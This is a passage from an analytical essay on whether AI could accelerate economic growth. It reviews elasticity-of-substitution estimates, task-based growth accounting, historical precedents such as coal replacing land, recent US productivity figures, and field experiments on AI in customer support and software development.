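Anyone who distrusts the measured cost of capital could reasonably choose an ε above 0.3. Averaging across studies also cannot remove an error they all share, as Gechert and colleagues acknowledge. But an ε of one lies outside every interval Gechert and colleagues calculate for the different choices of method.

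Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, found a higher range using only studies of the United States. They combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, put the long-run elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87, and rejected an elasticity of one. Erdil and Besiroglu used this range to choose a value for σ.

The two reviews disagree about why earlier studies differ. Knoblach and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how researchers model technical change, while Gechert and colleagues find that those modelling choices make little systematic difference. The review by Gechert and colleagues covers more than 100 countries, so the same choice may affect the two samples differently. Gechert and colleagues also write that nobody had previously addressed publication bias in this literature. If they are right, the American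 range may also be somewhat too high.

### The case for an elasticity above one

The best-known estimate above one comes from Neiman and Karabarbounis (2014). In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, they documented a fall in workers' share of income since the early 1980s in most countries and industries. They argued that computers and related advances had made investment goods cheaper, that firms responded by replacing labour with capital, and that this explains about half of the fall.

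The argument holds only if ε is above one, since otherwise cheaper machines would not raise capital's share of income. Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated an ε of about 1.25 by comparing how the price of capital and the labour share changed in different countries. At that value, if machines become 25 percent cheaper relative to workers, capital's income rises by about 7 percent relative to labour's.

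Glover and Short (2019) used the same data on labour shares and investment prices, but derived their method from the path an economy follows as it accumulates capital. They found an ε near or below one, and concluded that more capital per worker cannot explain the fall in the labour share. Gechert and colleagues count this as evidence that biases inflated the original estimate. *Capital Composition and the Declining Labor Share* adds that the price of capital relative to output has stayed roughly constant despite better technology. If so, firms had little price decline to respond to.

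Comparisons between countries are also the most likely to confuse the effects of prices with those of technology. If investment goods became cheapest in countries that were automating quickly for other reasons, such as competition from imports, researchers comparing countries would wrongly attribute the whole change to prices. Oberfield and Raval avoid some of this problem by comparing plants within one country, and their lower estimate suggests that shifts such as automation or offshoring are the more likely cause of the fall in manufacturing's labour share.

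The evidence therefore favours an ε below one for the economies studied, probably between 0.3 and 0.7. Under the two-factor model's growth condition, those economies could not have kept growing by accumulating machines alone. A falling labour share is consistent with this, because in the task model automation can raise capital's share even when ε and σ are both below one.

### What the estimates imply for tasks

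Nobody has measured σ across a complete list of the economy's tasks. Jones and Tonetti instead use ε as an upper bound on σ, because ε also includes the reassignment of tasks to machines. If ε is between 0.3 and 0.7, σ should be lower.

How far σ lies below an estimate depends on the method. A study that follows one economy over time may count gradual automation as technical change and remove it, which leaves an estimate closer to σ. A comparison of factories includes some automation, because a plant in a high-wage city may use a machine for a task that people do elsewhere. The plant-level range of 0.3 to 0.5 is therefore fairly strong evidence that σ is low inside a factory. It is weaker evidence about the whole economy, where customers can also stop buying products that need scarce work.

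The bound has another weakness. Estimates of ε measure how well the work machines already do replaces the work people do. When AI takes over part of human work, we need to know how well that part replaces the rest, for example how far better legal research can make up for fewer nurses. These two measures are the same in a model with a single σ but may differ in a real economy.

Evidence on occupations is more direct, but it is scarce and conflicting. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) set σ at 0.5 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. They take the value from Acemoglu and Restrepo and trace it to Humlum's 2019 estimate across three broad groups of occupations. They also cite Burstein, Morales and Vogel (2019) as an example of estimates above one across occupations.

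Both results could be correct. Two narrow occupations may do many of the same tasks, so an employer short of bookkeepers can hire accounting clerks. Broad groups, such as managers and manual workers, overlap much less. Oberfield and Raval find a similar pattern in what people buy. The elasticity of demand between plants in the same industry was between 3 and 7 in 1987, but between whole industries it is about one.

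An elasticity above one between occupations doesn't show that σ is above one, because occupations are not tasks. For AI that can do nearly all cognitive work but no physical work, the estimate for broad groups seems the better guide. But three groups of occupations are little evidence for a number that so many models use, so 0.5 is better seen as a reasonable assumption than a measurement.

### From small price changes to very large ones

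The choice of σ matters little for ordinary technical progress and enormously for the kind that people expect from AI. In Korinek and colleagues' model, the price of output depends on the cost of every task, so we can calculate how much more the same inputs would produce if some tasks became cheaper. Suppose tasks that account for a share s of costs become m times cheaper, and people and machines can move freely between tasks. Output then rises by a factor of

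[s·m^(σ−1) + 1 − s]^(1/(σ−1)).

At σ = 1, the formula becomes m^s. The table sets s at one third, roughly the share of costs that goes to half of all labour.

| Fall in the cost of these tasks | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | +3.5% | +3.5% | +3.6% | +3.7% |
| 90 percent | +56% | +68% | 2.2 times | 4 times |
| 99.9 percent | +77% | 2.2 times | 10 times | 334 times |

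After a 10 percent fall in cost, output gains are almost the same in all four economies. An economist could hardly tell the economies apart even with perfect output data, and would have to look at how spending shifted between tasks. After a thousandfold fall, output rises by 77 percent in one economy and 334-fold in another. The infinite-productivity formula gives similarly large differences, but in the table they appear long before productivity becomes infinite.

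Every entry also assumes that σ stays the same however far costs fall. Economists assume this to keep the mathematics simple, and small price changes cannot test it. Oberfield and Raval avoid the assumption by defining their elasticity only as the response to a small change in wages, given the plants that exist at the time. Wages in American cities differ by far less than a factor of 1,000, but some prices have fallen that far, and computing is the main example. The falling share of income that goes to computers suggests an elasticity below one even over a very large change.

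### Could AI change ε itself?

Most estimates of ε treat all capital as a single input, although a warehouse and a software system do different jobs. Jerbashian's *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital* separates traditional capital from information and communication technology (ICT) and intellectual property (IP), using data for nine European countries from 1996 to 2020. It finds that ICT and IP capital, taken together, is a gross substitute for labour, while traditional capital is a gross complement.

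This estimate is the strongest statistical hint that AI might differ from older machines, because AI consists largely of computers and software. If such capital becomes a larger share of the total, the average ε could rise without any change in how each kind of machine works. But the estimate depends on assumptions about technical change, and intellectual property covers much more than software that does people's work. Jerbashian also reports an elasticity above one that rose until 2008 and then fell, which gives little support for a steady rise.

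Other evidence also shows little sign of a large increase in ε. Gechert and colleagues find that estimates rise by about 0.004 a year as the data become more recent. At that rate, an ε of 0.3 would take 175 years to reach one. Oberfield and Raval find a slight fall in American manufacturing between 1972 and 2007, from 0.60 to 0.54 with plant-level elasticities held fixed. Factories installed many computers and robots in those 35 years, so better machines do not automatically raise ε.

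High wages might lead inventors to develop machines that replace people. Oberfield and Raval examine this in a model where the direction of invention depends on what is profitable. If ε is below one before inventors respond, their response moves it closer to one but never above it, so in this model the incentive to save labour is not enough to make machines gross substitutes for people.

But a slow trend does not rule out a sudden change. In Trammell and Korinek's example, machines and people become perfect substitutes as soon as a complete robot worker is worth building. Estimates from before that point could not be used to predict the change, because firms would not yet have bought any such robots. So ε could be low in past data and very high later, just as data from before engines were in use would have been little help in estimating how well they replace horses.

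If old estimates don't apply to AI, they can't support a high elasticity either, so optimists who predict one need separate evidence that AI can do the work. Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth plausible but caution against high confidence, partly because predicting it means extending economic models beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

Separate evidence would have to come from what AI can do and from firms that use it. If AI became much cheaper and a firm that adopted it produced far more with the same staff, without running short of some other kind of human work, that would suggest easy substitution within the firm. But even an ε well above one for the whole economy might not last, because ε falls back to σ once firms run out of tasks to automate.

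## The historical record: what past automation did to growth

Estimates of substitution come mostly from small differences in wages and prices, but economies have also been through much larger changes. Since 1870 Americans have adopted electric power, the internal combustion engine, semiconductors and the internet, and average income has grown about 2 percent a year throughout. Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist, points out that many such inventions automated work, including parts of research, and that apparently none changed the long-run growth rate.

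A steady growth rate fits two explanations. Automation may matter less for growth than people think, or, as Jones suggests, each great invention may have kept growth from slowing, and AI could simply be the next one. To choose between them, we need to know how much of past growth came from automation.

### Growth accounting with tasks

Jones and Tonetti use the task model to break down American productivity growth. They cover private business as a whole from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and four industries from 1987 to 2017: computers and electronics, motor vehicles, retail trade, and publishing, which includes software. They take their data on output, labour, capital and income shares from official statistics. In private business, TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year, and capital's share of income averaged 35 percent.

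In their version of the model,

TFP growth = z + h + s·(m − h),

where s is the capital share, h is how fast people improve at the tasks they do, m is how fast machines improve at theirs, and z is progress that belongs to neither, such as better products. The last term is the extra growth the economy gets because machines do some of its tasks and improve faster than people.

Nobody observes z, h or m directly. But the official statistics do imply that labour's overall effectiveness in private business grew by 2.3 percent a year. Part of that growth came from automation, which concentrates workers on fewer tasks. If machines take over a fraction x of people's remaining tasks each year, this adds x/(1 − σ) to the growth of labour's effectiveness. What is left over is

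z + h = 2.3 − x/(1 − σ).

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 and put x at 1.7 percent. Automation then accounts for 2.4 percentage points, which leaves z + h at about −0.1. Nearly all of the 1.2 percent must come from the last term, so machines must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people.

The finding that people barely improved in 73 years leaves out the gains from schooling, because the official statistics already count a better-educated workforce as more labour, not as higher TFP. Jones and Tonetti also think that, without a computer, today's graduates would probably not be much better than those of 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices.

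### Which tasks machines took over, and when

The calculation depends on x, which no statistical office records. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature on each industry, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. They asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector, limited to tasks that people could do and that firms already needed in 1950. ChatGPT then estimated how much of each task machines did, at intervals of about ten years. The automation share, β, is the simple average across tasks.

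For private business, β rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. The fraction of remaining tasks that machines took over each year was fairly stable, but fell slightly after 2000.

The boost to labour from automation depends on how many people the newly automated tasks had employed, as well as on the number of tasks. Automating a task that occupied a handful of workers frees very little labour for other work. Jones and Tonetti therefore assume that firms automate the tasks with high labour costs first, meaning that the tasks machines take over use, on average, at least as much labour as the average task people still do.

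Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox: tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. Evolution improved human vision and walking over millions of years, but it did not do the same for arithmetic. People are slow at arithmetic, so firms once needed rooms full of clerks to do it, and machines took over that work early. The argument is plausible, but Jones and Tonetti leave the assumption for future research to test.

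### Nothing at the switch, most of the growth afterwards

Firms save nothing at the moment they switch to a machine, as in the earlier example of the $40 machine, and the same is true of the whole economy if automation proceeds smoothly. One of Jones and Tonetti's answers to how much growth automation caused is therefore zero.

They compare this to asking how much growth comes from new firms. Apple and Google added almost nothing to the American economy in their first year, but if we count everything added by firms founded since 1900, new firms account for nearly all growth. Similarly, the gains from automating a task arrive as the machine improves. At a lead of 3.6 percentage points a year, the cost of doing a task by machine rather than by human labour fell about 14-fold between 1950 and 2023. Studies that compare a firm that automated with one that did not therefore measure a larger effect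 the longer they run.

To include the later gains, Jones and Tonetti imagine that machines had improved as they did but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the economy's tasks, and their services so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero, compared with the actual 42 percent in 2023. With so small a share, further improvement in machines adds almost nothing to growth. TFP growth would have been 1.0 percentage point a year lower, a reduction of 87 percent.

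| Sector and year of the freeze | TFP growth per year | Remaining tasks automated per year | Machines' lead over people per year | TFP growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, 1950 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| Agriculture, 1950 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2 points | 28% |
| Computers, 1987 | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, 1987 | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.5 points | 57% |
| Retail trade, 1987 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.5 points | 50% |
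| Software, 1987 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 3.8 points | 50% |

The last two columns are lower bounds if σ and the automation rates are right. Machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people in every sector. The losses in the four industries are smaller than in private business mainly because the freeze starts 37 years later. Agriculture loses less because its capital share was so high, at 66 percent in 2021, that it had further to fall, and because its machines had the smallest lead over people.

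The computer industry, the fastest-improving in the sample, is a partial exception. Up to 9 of its 12.8 points of growth came from z + h, which includes better products. Only about a fifth of its growth may have come from handing more tasks to machines.

If these results are roughly right, automation was the main source of growth but did not speed it up. This is possible in the task model because a constant x gives constant growth of x/(1 − σ), or 2.4 percent for the figures here. A century of steady growth therefore does not show that automation is unable to speed up growth, since x may never have risen for long.

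### How far to trust the 87 percent

Estimates of how much automation contributed to past growth changed considerably in early 2026. In a January draft, Jones and Tonetti used a σ of 0.5 and found that freezing automation would have reduced TFP growth by 134 percent, with machines improving 6.2 points a year faster than people. A month later, Balsinde reported in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk they gave, that automation explained around half of growth. The March draft lowered σ to 0.3 and put the reduction in TFP growth at 87 percent. With a σ of 0.1, the reduction is 57 percent.

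In this calculation, automation matters less when tasks are harder to substitute, though one might expect the opposite. The calculation divides the measured automation rate by 1 − σ, so with a higher σ, more of labour's growing effectiveness is attributed to automation and less to people. The result at σ = 0.5 is hard to believe, because it implies that TFP would have fallen for 73 years without further automation. Either σ is lower than 0.5, x is lower than ChatGPT's estimate, or something else was reducing productivity.

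The bigger problem is the automation rate, which ChatGPT estimated. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the "weak link" in their results. If the true rate is half of ChatGPT's estimate, machines' lead over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1 in private business and becomes negative in software. With a lead of 0.1 points, their formula implies that the loss from freezing automation could be 4 percent of TFP growth or less.

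Halving the rate requires only a modest disagreement about the facts. ChatGPT's figures imply that people still did 19 percent of the listed tasks in 2023. At half the rate, they would have done 36 percent. It would be difficult to distinguish these two economies using a list of tasks, and even harder to say how much of each task machines did in 1957.

The measured pace of automation also depends on how ChatGPT divides work into tasks. A list with separate entries for twenty factory operations but only one for looking after a patient will make automation look faster than it was. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times, which would show how consistent the answers are but would not remove an error that appears every time.

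The imaginary freeze also assumes that machines would have improved just as quickly even if nobody could have used them for new tasks. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that researchers would probably have worked on other things. If those researchers had found better ways to help people with their remaining tasks, the loss would have been smaller.

The accounting makes a reasonable case that automation contributed much of past growth, but it does not establish what share. It also cannot be evidence that tasks are complements, because it assumes that σ is below one.

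Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) raises a different objection, that the data end between 2017 and 2023. It argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they learned on one task to others, but that the effect was still too small to appear in the figures. That could be true. x held steady for 70 years with machines that each did a narrow job, which puts no upper limit on x for machines that can learn most jobs. But the data give no basis for predicting a jump either, so the case for one has to rest on what AI can now do.

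### Computers as a test of complementarity

Computing offers a more direct test of whether tasks are complements, because its price has fallen so far. Jones notes that desktop computers have about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Productivity has risen far less than that. The share of income that goes to computers is more informative. If computers were gross substitutes for everything else, that share should have soared as they became cheaper.

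Jones and Tonetti find that it did not. In private business, computers' share of income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the internet boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. (Private business is about three quarters of the economy, which probably explains why Jones has elsewhere described the decline as a fall from 3 to 2 percent of output.)

We can calculate what different elasticities of substitution between computing and everything else would have implied. If computing becomes m times cheaper relative to other inputs, and people use it for the same things as before, the ratio of computer income to all other income changes by a factor of m^(e−1), where e is that elasticity. Suppose computing became 100 times cheaper after 2000, starting from a 4.3 percent share of income.

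| Elasticity, e | Computers' share of income after the price fall |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% |
| 0.92 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 82% |

The historical record rules out the bottom row. Even after a very large fall in price, computers behaved nothing like a strong substitute for the rest of the economy. This evidence is valuable because estimates from ordinary wage differences cannot test price changes this large.

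The observed share doesn't match the top row either. Taken at face value, it implies an elasticity only slightly below one, far above the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use. This is probably because people kept finding new tasks for computers, which raised computers' share while falling prices lowered it. New tasks would also explain why the share rose in the late 1990s. Computing was getting cheaper then too, so a constant elasticity below one would by itself have made the share fall.

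The falling share is thus compatible with a σ of 0.3 and many new uses, or with a σ of 0.9 and hardly any. Under the infinite-productivity formula, making a third of the economy infinitely productive raises output by 19 percent in the first case and about 38-fold in the second. The test supports a σ below one but doesn't show how far below. It also covers a period when people still had to decide what computers should do. The figures come from a 2024 Bureau of Labor Statistics release, which predates most of the present spending on AI.

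### When coal replaced land

In at least one case, a new technology seems to have removed an economy's main bottleneck. Before the Industrial Revolution, land supplied nearly all food and most fuel, building material and fodder for working animals. Nobody could make more land, so as the population grew, more people had to share the same fields and output per person stagnated.

A forum essay, *Explosive growth from substitution*, argues that Britain's growth accelerated because the country found substitutes for land. It relies on a 2025 study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, who fitted a single model of growth to centuries of British data on population, wages, capital and land rents. According to the essay, they attribute much of the acceleration to a change in how much production depended on land.

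The crucial evidence is land rent. From about 1750, Britain's population, wages and capital stock all grew quickly, but rents stayed almost flat. They should have soared, because more people and equipment were using a fixed amount of land. Suppose land earns 20 percent of income and output triples. If production depends on land as much as before, rents triple too. If rents stay the same, land's share of income falls to less than 7 percent.

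Accumulation alone doesn't easily explain flat land rents, because in the standard production function, adding other inputs to a fixed amount of land always raises its rent unless those inputs are perfect substitutes for land. So the way people produced things must have changed. The essay's explanation is steam power, which spread at about the time growth took off and let coal replace wood, animals and the fields that fed them.

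The timing fits, although coal was probably not the only cause. Britain also imported food, cotton and timber, which amounts to using other countries' land. These imports would hold down British rents even without new technology. A country can relieve a shortage of land or labour through imports, but the world as a whole cannot.

As a precedent for AI, the case gives some support to both sides. It shows that an economy can get around an input that had limited it for all of recorded history. The essay also describes two centuries of slow change beforehand, from 1600 to 1800, when cities and small-scale manufacturing expanded but land still limited them. A long period of slow change therefore does not prove that a bottleneck is permanent.

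However, land had relatively few uses, and cheap energy could replace it in several of them at once, whereas people do a far wider range of work. The essay acknowledges this and adds that AI could still depend on labour in its own supply chain, in work that complements it, or in sectors such as health care where demand rises quickly with income.

Growth in Britain rose from almost nothing to a modest rate and then levelled off, so it was not explosive in the strict sense, despite the essay's title. It levelled off because labour began to limit output once land no longer did. If machines replaced labour too, the next limit would be something else that people cannot produce, such as energy or raw materials. The theory suggests that removing the labour limit could have a much larger effect on growth, because the economy would then run mainly on things people can accumulate. British history cannot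 confirm this, since nobody has yet seen such an economy.

The essay concludes from this comparison that the best early sign of a break with the past would be a falling labour share within AI's own supply chain, from chip design and manufacturing to data centres and electricity. If producing AI needed hardly any labour, and AI became a large part of the economy, the number of workers would no longer limit output. The essay's author knows of no serious attempt to measure this share.

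### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked in the national statistics for early signs of a singularity, a point after which growth accelerates sharply because improvements in computing and AI spread through the whole economy. He considers the key question to be how well information can substitute for conventional inputs. If they are good enough substitutes, ever cheaper computing eventually drives growth by itself, and several statistics should begin to change well before then.

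| Statistic | Expected change as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Accelerates | Slowing |
| Capital's share of income | Approaches 100 percent | Rising slowly |
| Price of capital goods | Falls ever faster | Falling fast only for computers |
| Capital relative to output | Rises steeply | Falling slightly |
| Information's share of all capital | Approaches 100 percent | Rising slowly |
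| Wages | Accelerate | Slowing |

Four of Nordhaus's six tests for an economic singularity fail outright. The other two show changes in the direction a singularity would require, but at the pace he measured, reaching one would take roughly a century or more. The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises his conclusion as no singularity before 2100.

The tests are good evidence that no such acceleration was under way in his data. They are much weaker as a forecast, because they extend a slow trend in a straight line, while growth that feeds on itself starts slowly and then speeds up. In the earlier example of an economy where computing power grows by 20 percent a year and can do all work, labour's share of income falls from one half to about 1 percent in 25 years.

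Capital's share may also be a poor early warning, because it can barely change while automation spreads. In Jones and Tonetti's data, it was 35 percent in 1950 and 33 percent in 2000, although they estimate that machines went from doing a third of all tasks to nearly three quarters over that period. The share then rose to 42 percent by 2023. At that pace it would take about 150 years to reach 100 percent, so the newer data do not change the result of Nordhaus's test.

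### The latest American figures

From 2017 to 2024, output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew by about 2 percent a year, 1.2 percentage points faster than from 2012 to 2017. Software, including the research behind it, contributed about half of the growth and about half of the acceleration. Most of those years came before today's AI spread, so the acceleration is not clear evidence of AI's effect.

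Economists disagree about what has happened since. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas (2026) sees signs of productivity gains from AI. He had previously thought that AI had not yet affected the aggregate figures, but changed his view after a large upward revision of the official data. Another revision could reverse that conclusion. In August the Federal Reserve described productivity growth as strong, while Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, still asked whether productivity was accelerating.

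The figures are also noisy. Suppose productivity growth typically differs from its trend by 1.5 percentage points in any one year. It would then take about nine years of data to detect a one-point rise in the trend with reasonable confidence, but only two or three years to detect a two-point rise. A very large acceleration would therefore soon show up in the statistics, and none has, but the data cannot yet rule out a moderate one. Even a clear rise would not show whether growth had increased permanently or only temporarily, through a level effect.

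Workers' share of income fell mostly before the recent spread of AI. Jones and Tonetti put it at 67 percent in private business in 2000 and 58 percent in 2023. According to *Explosive growth from substitution*, the share has not declined much so far in the 2020s.

We would expect labour's share of income to fall if machines were taking over tasks faster than their services became cheaper. But it can also fall when firms use more short-lived equipment. Gross income includes the money firms need to replace worn-out capital, and AI chips wear out or become obsolete quickly. If depreciation rises from 17 to 18 percent of gross income, and workers keep the same share of what remains, their pay falls from 58 to about 57.3 percent of gross income. A small drop in labour's share therefore need not mean that owners are gaining at workers' expense.

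Investment has changed the most. The Richmond Fed reported that AI investment accounted for nearly 92 percent of American growth in the first half of 2025, more than consumer spending did. Klein notes that the Federal Reserve also described capital investment as strong in the summer of 2026.

Figures like the 92 percent exaggerate what AI adds to domestic output, potentially by a lot, because they count investment before subtracting imports. When an American firm buys a $1 million server from abroad, investment and imports both rise by $1 million. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so the purchase itself adds nothing.

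Spending in dollars also reflects prices as well as quantities. A note from the Federal Reserve (2026) tracks the cost of leading AI chips per unit of computing power and describes fast memory as an increasingly binding constraint as models grow. Samsung and SK Hynix supply about 70 percent of the world's main type of computer memory. If the price of that memory jumps, firms spend more for the same number of machines, and the build-out appears to have sped up.

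A new data centre counts as output as soon as it is built, whether or not the AI inside ever does useful work. High investment shows that firms expect large returns, but it is only the first half of the capital feedback loop. In the second half, the machines produce enough extra output to fund the next round of investment. That would have to appear later, as higher productivity outside the industries that build AI.

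That delay could be long. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson see the present as a return of the paradox that Solow noticed in 1987, when computers seemed to be everywhere except in the productivity statistics. They think this is mainly because firms need years to reorganise their work around a new technology. Rinehart (2026) testified to the US Senate that factories did not complete their move to electric power until the 1940s, some 60 years after the first power stations. Factory owners got little benefit from switching to electric motors alone and had to redesign their buildings and routines as well.

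Jones and Tonetti's accounting predicts a delay for a separate reason, which is that most of the gain from automating a task comes later, as the machine improves. But a long delay can also be used to excuse a technology that never produces the promised gains, because the aggregate figures look the same in both cases until the gains arrive.

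## Experiments and workplace data: from faster tasks to finished work

Experiments can directly measure AI's effect on individual workers or firms, but most of them time a single task, and customers buy finished products. If a job has five one-hour steps and AI makes two of them ten times faster, the job takes 3.2 hours instead of 5. That is 36 percent less time, so a worker finishes 56 percent more jobs in the same hours.

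The gain can be far smaller when the faster step is a small part of the whole process. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory where one operator ran a machine, soldered motor cables by hand and inspected the finished motors. Once a robot did the soldering, that stage could handle 81 to 99 percent more motors. But the stage had taken only a tenth of the 53 minutes needed for each motor, so the estimated gain for the whole process, based on the sum of all stage times, was about 5 percent. If all the stages ran at once and soldering was the slowest, the same robot could have raised output much more.

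### When one bad step spoils the product

Accuracy matters as well as speed, because a mistake in one step can ruin the work done in all the others. Michael Kremer modelled this in 1993 and named the model after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, as restated in *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025), a firm's output is its workers' individual outputs multiplied together.

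Suppose making a product takes five steps, each step goes right 90 percent of the time, and a mistake at any step spoils the product. Only 59 percent of products then come out right. If perfect machines take over two of the steps, the figure rises to 73 percent, but mistakes in the three human steps still spoil more than a quarter of the products. Better machines save more products when the people doing the other steps are more reliable. If those people got each step right 99 percent of the time, the same machines would save 18 products in every hundred instead of 14.

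Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that workers can move their time to the tasks they keep. A worker might hand two of five tasks to a machine that does them no better. If the extra time raises the quality of each of the other three by 10 percent, the product is worth 33 percent more. Workers' income can therefore rise while automation is partial.

Many studies predict job losses from the share of a job's tasks that AI can do. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that this method overstates displacement when tasks are complements. They also expect automation to come in jumps, because automating one task changes the return to automating the others. A firm may therefore adopt several machines together even if each has improved gradually.

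### Why the order of the steps matters

Somebody usually has to check what AI produces, and the number of checks depends on the order of the steps. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) give the example of a data scientist who defines a question, finds data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the three middle steps in a row, the data scientist has to check only the draft. They call such a run of steps a chain.

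Suppose a check takes 15 minutes, AI's working time is negligible, each AI step succeeds 90 percent of the time, and people restart anything that fails. Checking the three steps separately takes 50 minutes on average, while checking them as one chain takes 21.

Now suppose the data scientist could do the analysis by hand in ten minutes, while having AI do it and checking the result takes 17. Doing it by hand breaks the chain, so the other two steps need separate checks and the total rises to 43 minutes. The firm should therefore give the analysis to AI, even though a person is faster at it.

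Chaining steps together saves time only if AI is reliable enough. At a success rate of 50 percent, the three-step chain takes two hours on average, compared with an hour and a half when each step is checked separately. Small improvements in AI may therefore change little until AI is reliable enough to make reorganising a whole workflow worthwhile. The gain also depends on whether the steps that suit AI are next to each other, because each isolated step needs its own check.

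Passing work between people is also costly. Firms can avoid some hand-offs by giving each worker a broader job, but they then have to pay for a wider range of skills. AI makes broad jobs cheaper by taking over some skilled steps, but it may also make hand-offs cheaper, so the model does not predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues tested the theory with data on the tasks people give to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and on the order of steps in business processes. AI does consecutive steps more often than would be expected by chance. It is also more likely to do a given kind of step in workflows where it does the neighbouring steps. AI does a smaller share of the work when the steps that suit it are scattered.

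These are correlations, and neighbouring steps might go to AI together simply because they use the same software. The theory's most doubtful assumption is that a long chain takes no longer to check than a short one. For example, someone who reads a polished report may not notice that the analysis behind it used the wrong data.

### Trials in customer support and coding

In customer support, little work remains once an agent has dealt with the customer, so most of a gain in speed should carry through to finished work. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied support agents who used an AI assistant. The agents' productivity rose by 14 to 15 percent on average and by 34 percent among novices, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026). *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that when the assistant was down, agents who had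 used it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, which suggests they had learned from it.

AI can also make work worse. *When the Scaffold Stays On* describes another experiment, in which consultants worked on a problem beyond the abilities of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Those who used the model were 19 percent less likely to find a correct solution. In an O-ring job, such an error could outweigh the time AI saves elsewhere.

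Trials of coding tools have produced widely varying results. In an early trial, developers built a simple web server 56 percent faster with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type. Cui and colleagues then ran three field experiments with 4,867 developers and found that Copilot increased completed tasks by 26 percent, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). They also counted pull requests, which are proposed changes that other developers check before adding them to a program. Weekly pull requests rose by 13 to 22 percent at Microsoft but only 8 to 9 percent at Accenture.

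In METR's first trial, by contrast, tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use the AI tools of early 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 40 percent). *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes the trial, in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each task. The developers had expected AI to make them faster.

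In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer tools, but it considers the results unreliable (METR, 2026). More developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If these developers gain the most from AI, the trial understates the speed-up. Ten developers who returned from the first trial were 18 percent faster with AI, and 47 new participants were 4 percent faster.

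*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6 percent overall and 12 percent for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The true effect was probably larger, and the tools have improved since. This kind of trial is also hard to repeat, because fewer and fewer developers are willing to work without AI.

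### From written code to released software

After developers write code, they save related changes in bundles called commits, submit them for review as pull requests, and eventually publish a new version, called a release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers through all these stages on GitHub, a code-sharing platform. They compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers who were active a year earlier.

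The table shows the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete means tools like the original Copilot. Supervised agents write and edit code while a developer oversees them.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
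| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Agents that work alone add to these gains. With all three kinds of tool, commits rise by 180 percent, projects by about 50 percent and releases by about 30 percent.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The autocomplete figures fit best if the elasticity of substitution between these two inputs is 0.25, which makes them strong complements. If AI raises output at one stage by a factor G, it raises output at the next stage by a factor H, where

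H^(−3) = 0.75·G^(−3) + 0.25.

If AI made code writing infinitely fast and changed nothing else, the first term would be zero at the next stage, and output there would rise by 59 percent. Applying the formula to the remaining stages gives only about 9 percent more releases, roughly what autocomplete has already achieved. In this model, the larger gain from agents has to come from help with later stages, and further progress towards finished software depends on AI that can review, combine and test code as well as write it.

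The elasticity of 0.25 is more direct evidence of complementary tasks than most estimates in economics, but it covers only software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang call it suggestive because they assume the same elasticity at every stage and hold human effort fixed. Counting releases may also understate progress, since a release with twice as many new features still counts as one.

Part of the measured gain could come from developers adopting tools when they are about to be busy. The study tested for this using Docker, a programming tool without AI. Docker adopters made 23 percent more commits, far below the 109 percent increase for supervised agents. The release figures are less certain. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised releases by 29 percent, but the estimates for the two other supervised agents were close to zero.

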